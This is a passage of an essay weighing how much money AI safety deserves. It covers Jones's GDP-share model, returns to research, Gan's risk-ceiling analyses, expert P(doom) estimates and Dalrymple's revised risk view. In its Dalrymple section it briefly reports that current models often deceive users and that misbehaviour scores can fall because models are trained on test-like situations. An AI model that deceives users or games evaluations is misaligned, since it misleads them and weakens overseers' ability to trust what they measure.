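Jones finds that if T is 10 years, the best s is 15.8% of GDP, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The share is so large because American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

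Estimates of the value of life draw on decades of research, but there is no such research on ξ. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls the value-of-life argument incomplete until someone answers "how effective is mitigation?" He assumes an answer in his model, and the table shows how the result depends on that assumption. Jones reports the rows for 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the others come from solving his equation with the same baseline values.

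| ξ (share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates) | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| 0.3 | 13.6 | 0.81% |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| 0.99 | 6.9 | 0.52% |

Recommended spending is highest when money is moderately effective at improving safety. If money does little, safety work isn't worth much of anyone's income, and if it does a lot, a smaller budget is enough. A recommendation of about 7% of GDP could therefore mean that safety work hardly helps or that it helps enormously.

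With the other values at baseline, the best budget is zero if ξ is below about 0.15 but already 1% of GDP at about 0.16. The same jump appears when Jones varies all the main parameters at once. In 10 million simulations, he drew ξ evenly between 0 and 0.99, δ₀ between 0 and 2%, and φ between 0 and 1, and he also varied the value of life and the number of years. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% in 65.1%, so fewer than 2% fell in between.

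Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios. The conclusion doesn't depend on caring about future generations, since his baseline gives them no weight. It doesn't require a high estimate of the risk either, since he assumes 1%, well below the median of 5% or 10% that he cites from a survey of AI researchers. The value of ξ can also be imprecise, as long as it is comfortably above the threshold.

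The result depends on ξ being above the threshold in most cases, which it is largely because ξ is drawn evenly between 0 and 0.99. Such a draw gives a 50% chance that a year's GDP would eliminate at least half of the removable risk. With everything else at baseline, 84% of the draws justify spending 1% or more. If ξ is instead drawn evenly across orders of magnitude from 0.001 to 0.99, as Cotton-Barratt does for the difficulty of a problem, only 27% do. Someone who has no idea how well safety spending works could defend either distribution.

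### An exponential curve instead of a logarithm

Jones's curve is exponential, so each extra *dollar* removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, whereas in the log-returns model each *doubling* of total effort removes the same number of percentage points. The two curves differ most over the first dollars, which matters for a field as small as alignment.

Suppose people have spent $3 billion on reducing the risk so far, and that on both curves, spending a full year's GDP of $30 trillion would remove 0.25 percentage points of risk. Raising the total from $3 billion to $300 billion covers half of the doublings between $3 billion and $30 trillion, so under log returns it removes half of the 0.25 points, or 0.125 points. On the exponential curve, it removes about 0.0035 points, roughly a thirty-sixth as much.

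After that the logarithm flattens out, so log returns make Jones's largest recommended budgets smaller. With the rest of his baseline unchanged, the best budget falls from 15.8% of GDP a year to about 3%. But log returns also make it much harder to justify spending nothing. If a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, the best budget rises from zero to about 0.65%.

Even a correct ξ wouldn't measure the returns to alignment research alone, because Jones's risk includes people misusing AI, for example to design a virus, and his slides list slowing AI development and focusing on narrow AI as possible uses of the money.

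### How productive would safety research have to be?

We can ask how badly safety research could work before a plan failed, instead of assuming how well it works. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, does this for a regulator who wants to promise both that the monthly chance of catastrophe will stay under a cap and that no new level of AI capability will arrive more than 12 months late.

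Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, so he fits his scenario to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody did any safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a company used all its computing power for safety research at the fitted productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them together would take 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a 12-month delay would give researchers at most 30 months. The company can therefore keep both promises, to stay under the cap and to delay by no more than 12 months, only if the productivity of safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) of the fitted value.

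This is progress, because checking whether a quantity exceeds a threshold is easier than measuring it. But the threshold is 57% of a number that came from judgement, and no experiment has shown that safety research exceeds it.

Some decisions depend less on the unknown numbers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from a company's customers or from its capabilities research. His answer is the same whether full-speed development carries a 75% or a 25% chance of catastrophe, but it changes with how much the extra computing power improves safety, so the lack of a measured return matters here too. The results are best read as Gan describes them, as a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk.

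### Can theory replace local data?

A funder could look at how research has gone in other fields instead of assuming a value. Cotton-Barratt argues that we can expect logarithmic returns even in a field with no data of its own. He predicted this pattern from theory, and found Rescher's work only because he then knew what to search for. With a theory, he says, people can identify which features of a field produce the pattern, such as many separate problems with widely varying costs, and check for those features directly.

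He applies the same reasoning outside research. Opportunities to improve a person's life range from buying clean drinking water to moving into a mansion, and people tend to take the cheap and valuable ones first. The theory therefore predicts that quality of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, which is roughly what economists find. He also cites the steady arrival of new drugs while spending grew exponentially, but this example is weaker now because American drug approvals have since risen.

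The argument is a good reason to expect diminishing returns in alignment if the field consists of many separate problems, but it doesn't give the slope of the returns curve. In the same essay, Cotton-Barratt estimated the slope for medicine from the observed rise in healthy life expectancy.

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) tries to put limits on the slope. He defines tractability as the expected share of a problem solved by doubling the resources devoted to it, and takes 10% as typical. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for an expected 10% of a solution. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that, since 1,000 times the resources would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis. One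 doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than usual, but important problems that easy are rare because someone has usually solved them already. Most problems would therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling.

Kwa was arguing against people who dismiss a cause that is 300 times larger than another by saying it might also be 100 times less tractable, and the argument works fairly well against them. 80,000 Hours used a scale on which tractability could vary 10,000-fold, and Kwa gives a good reason to think that range is too wide.

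The measured fields barely fit inside his range. The slope for chips is 36 times the slope for corn, and these are only a handful of fields that economists chose because they could measure them. To express the slopes as shares of a problem, someone also has to define what solving it means. If the goal is a thousandfold increase in output, doubling research solves 50% of the problem for chips and 1.4% for corn. If the goal is only to double output, doubling research solves 14% of the problem for corn and overshoots the goal for chips.

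How much of alignment a day's work solves also depends on how the problem is defined. A commenter on Kwa's post imagines a researcher who will solve alignment after 20 years. The same day's work solves a tiny share of "solve alignment" but nearly all of "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow". Another commenter suspects that people define problems so that they always look mostly unsolved. For example, few people would say that the world has solved more than 90% of undernourishment, although fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. If this suspicion is right, the narrow range of tractability partly reflects how people define problems.

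Kwa also lists exceptions, and alignment could be one of them. A problem may be far less tractable if it has no solution or if nobody has a plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming gave the lack of a plan as the reason for not working on teleportation at Bell Labs, however valuable it would have been. One commenter cites Rob Bensinger of MIRI as saying that the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core of the alignment problem. Researchers who expect to align each model with the help of the previous one would disagree, so whether Kwa's range applies to alignment depends on who is right.

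Even if it does apply, the range is too wide for most budget decisions. Expanding a field's cumulative effort by 10% is about a seventh of a doubling. It would solve about 0.14% of the problem at the bottom of Kwa's range and about 14% at the top. (The log-returns curve he starts from is also, as another commenter puts it, essentially an ignorance prior.)

### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

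Experts can also judge the difficulty of alignment directly. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a widely shared scale that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. (P versus NP is a famous question in computer science about whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly.)

A log-returns model can use this scale if someone attaches amounts of effort to it. Rough estimates, mostly by language models, put work on steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and the rocketry that led to the Moon landings at about 3.5 million. Estimates for alignment so far range from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. Starting from 10,000, total effort on alignment would have to double about once to match steam-engine safety and double more than eight times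 to match the rocketry.

To choose between the two, people compare how far each field had got after the same amount of work. At 10,000 person-years, engineers had nearly finished making steam engines safe, while rocket engineers were still test-firing captured German V-2s. But someone who says that alignment today looks more like steam engines than rockets has already judged how much of alignment is done, which is what people were using the comparison to find out. P versus NP doesn't fit the method, because mathematicians have put only a few thousand person-years into it since 1971, as so few people can make progress on it.

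Forecasts of when researchers will solve alignment are rare. At an AI safety meeting in London in the summer of 2022, fourteen people gave forecasts for AGI, but very few had ever worked out a date for alignment. Those who gave one ended up at about 2037. Some of the participants later assigned that date a standard deviation of ten years, compared it with a public forecast for AGI, and calculated a 58.73% chance that alignment would come first. The inputs seem too rough to justify two decimal places. The calculation also treats the two dates as independent, although faster AI progress could bring alignment forward by automating the research, or leave less time for it.

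Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are much more common than measured returns, and they vary widely. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave their probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a description of such numbers as "gut feeling".

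A more elaborate method doesn't necessarily help. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes an earlier estimate by the same writer, which combined probabilities for 11 separate claims into a 37.5% risk. The writer thought that was far too high and corrected for bias and other factors, which brought it down to 3.38%. A year later, the writer's estimate was 17.42%. The corrections had changed the first result elevenfold, more than any plausible error in one of the 11 steps would have.

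A funder needs at least two estimates of risk, for different amounts of effort, to work out how much extra effort reduces it. Ryan Greenblatt comes closer to giving these when he says, in Transformer, that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has put the risk from one kind of misalignment at 10% if nobody worked on AI safety and 5% if 20,000 people did.

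Christiano's pair still doesn't determine the slope, because a logarithm can't start from zero. If the first 100 people make no difference and log returns start there, each doubling removes about 0.65 percentage points of risk. If log returns start at 1,000 people, each doubling removes about 1.2 points. But the pair is the right kind of judgement to ask experts for, and few have published one.

### How David Dalrymple changed his mind

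In January 2026, David Dalrymple cut his estimate of extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress, so research could lower the risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points. That limit is useful to a funder, but the estimate doesn't show how much research the reduction would take. Nor was Dalrymple reporting that alignment research had become more productive.

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, explained his reasons in two published conversations. In *Dialogue* (Alfour and davidad), he says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models grasped what it means to be good, beyond imitating the values of the people who wrote their training data. He thinks goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that many different minds would arrive at independently. He had believed something similar until 2012. He gave up the idea after AlphaGo beat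 the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because the win showed that a system could become strategically brilliant without any moral sense. His confidence returned "as a result of talking to LLMs about it".

Lowering the probability of extinction from 45% to 6.5%, as Dalrymple did, means dividing the odds by about 12, so his new evidence would have to be about 12 times as likely in a world where humanity survives as in one where AI kills everyone. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (Vals and davidad), he lists three sources of evidence. The first is research on emergent misalignment, in which models trained to misbehave in one narrow way go on to misbehave in many others. Dalrymple takes this to mean that good behaviour can spread just as broadly. The second is the fall in scores for misaligned behaviour since about mid-2024. The third is what he calls "non-transferable, non-data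 evidence from direct investigation".

Other people can check the first two pieces of evidence, but neither seems strong enough to move the odds twelvefold. Emergent misalignment is at least as good a reason for worry as for reassurance, because a small flaw in training could spread. And scores can fall because developers train on situations like the test, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail. So most of the shift seems to rest on the private evidence. Dalrymple says that existing benchmarks capture the property he means "not well", and that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience with language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours.

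Gabriel Alfour, who disputes all this in *Dialogue*, thinks long conversations with a model also change the person having them. People's associations and tastes adapt to whatever they spend time with, so experience with a model may make someone a less independent judge of it. He would give more weight to impressions that came from putting models in many real moral situations and recording whether they acted well. Dalrymple accepts part of the objection, saying he would have stayed away from language models if his only concern had been his own epistemic integrity.

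Alfour and Dalrymple also agree that current models often deceive their users. Alfour thinks this shows that the models haven't grasped goodness, while Dalrymple thinks it shows that they have grasped it but don't yet apply it reliably, like a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in an exam. Dalrymple already expects some deception, so more examples won't change his mind much. To make his claim testable, he would need to say how quickly the deception should decline, and by when.

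His account does suggest an experiment. Dalrymple believes that today's best models are in the right "basin", meaning that if they reflected on and improved themselves without outside interference, they would more likely than not become better. Researchers could let a small model produce the training data and feedback for its successor, repeat this for several generations, and have people who weren't involved audit each one. Continued improvement in behaviour on the audits would support his view, while drift or decline would count against it. The result would apply only to models like the ones in the experiment, but anyone could inspect it.

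Neither estimate would settle how much to spend, because the budget also depends on how much risk the spending can remove. In Jones's model, with everything else at baseline, a 45% risk justifies spending 54% of GDP a year and a 6.5% risk justifies 35%. These budgets are absurdly large and take the model far outside the range Jones used, but a sevenfold reduction in risk lowers the budget by only about a third. At a 6.5% risk, the budget would fall to zero if spending a year's GDP could eliminate less than about 2.5% of the removable risk.

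### Keeping score

Forecasters usually find out how good they are by comparing their probabilities with what happened, but this hardly works for extinction. Suppose one person puts the risk over the next 20 years at 45%, another puts it at 6.5%, and both spread the risk evenly over time. Five years of survival would favour the lower estimate by only 1.14 to 1, and surviving all 20 years would favour it by 1.7 to 1. If both expect the danger to come only from systems that don't exist yet, surviving until those systems arrive would favour neither estimate.

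It is more practical to score the same people on questions that get an answer soon. One example is whether training that removes some misbehaviour from a developer's own tests will also halve it on an audit the developer hasn't seen. The usual Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If the answer is yes, someone who said 80% scores 0.04 and someone who said 30% scores 0.49. One question is too few to compare forecasters, but scores on fifty would show whose judgement about current models deserves more weight. Dalrymple has already made at least one forecast that could become such a question, namely that within a few years people will widely recognise some language models as safe and effective for mental health treatment.

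To learn how much more a team would achieve with more money, a funder would have to ask forecasters to predict the team's results with its present budget and with twice as much. Each team will get only one of those budgets, so only one of its two forecasts can be scored. But if the funder chose at random which of several similar teams got the larger budget, both sets of forecasts could be scored, and the difference between the teams' results would itself be a small measurement of returns.

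A good forecasting record on such questions would cover only models that people can supervise. Greenblatt expects that once models are far beyond human ability, "lots of stuff starts breaking down". Two forecasters with the same scores on questions about current models could still disagree about whether he is right.
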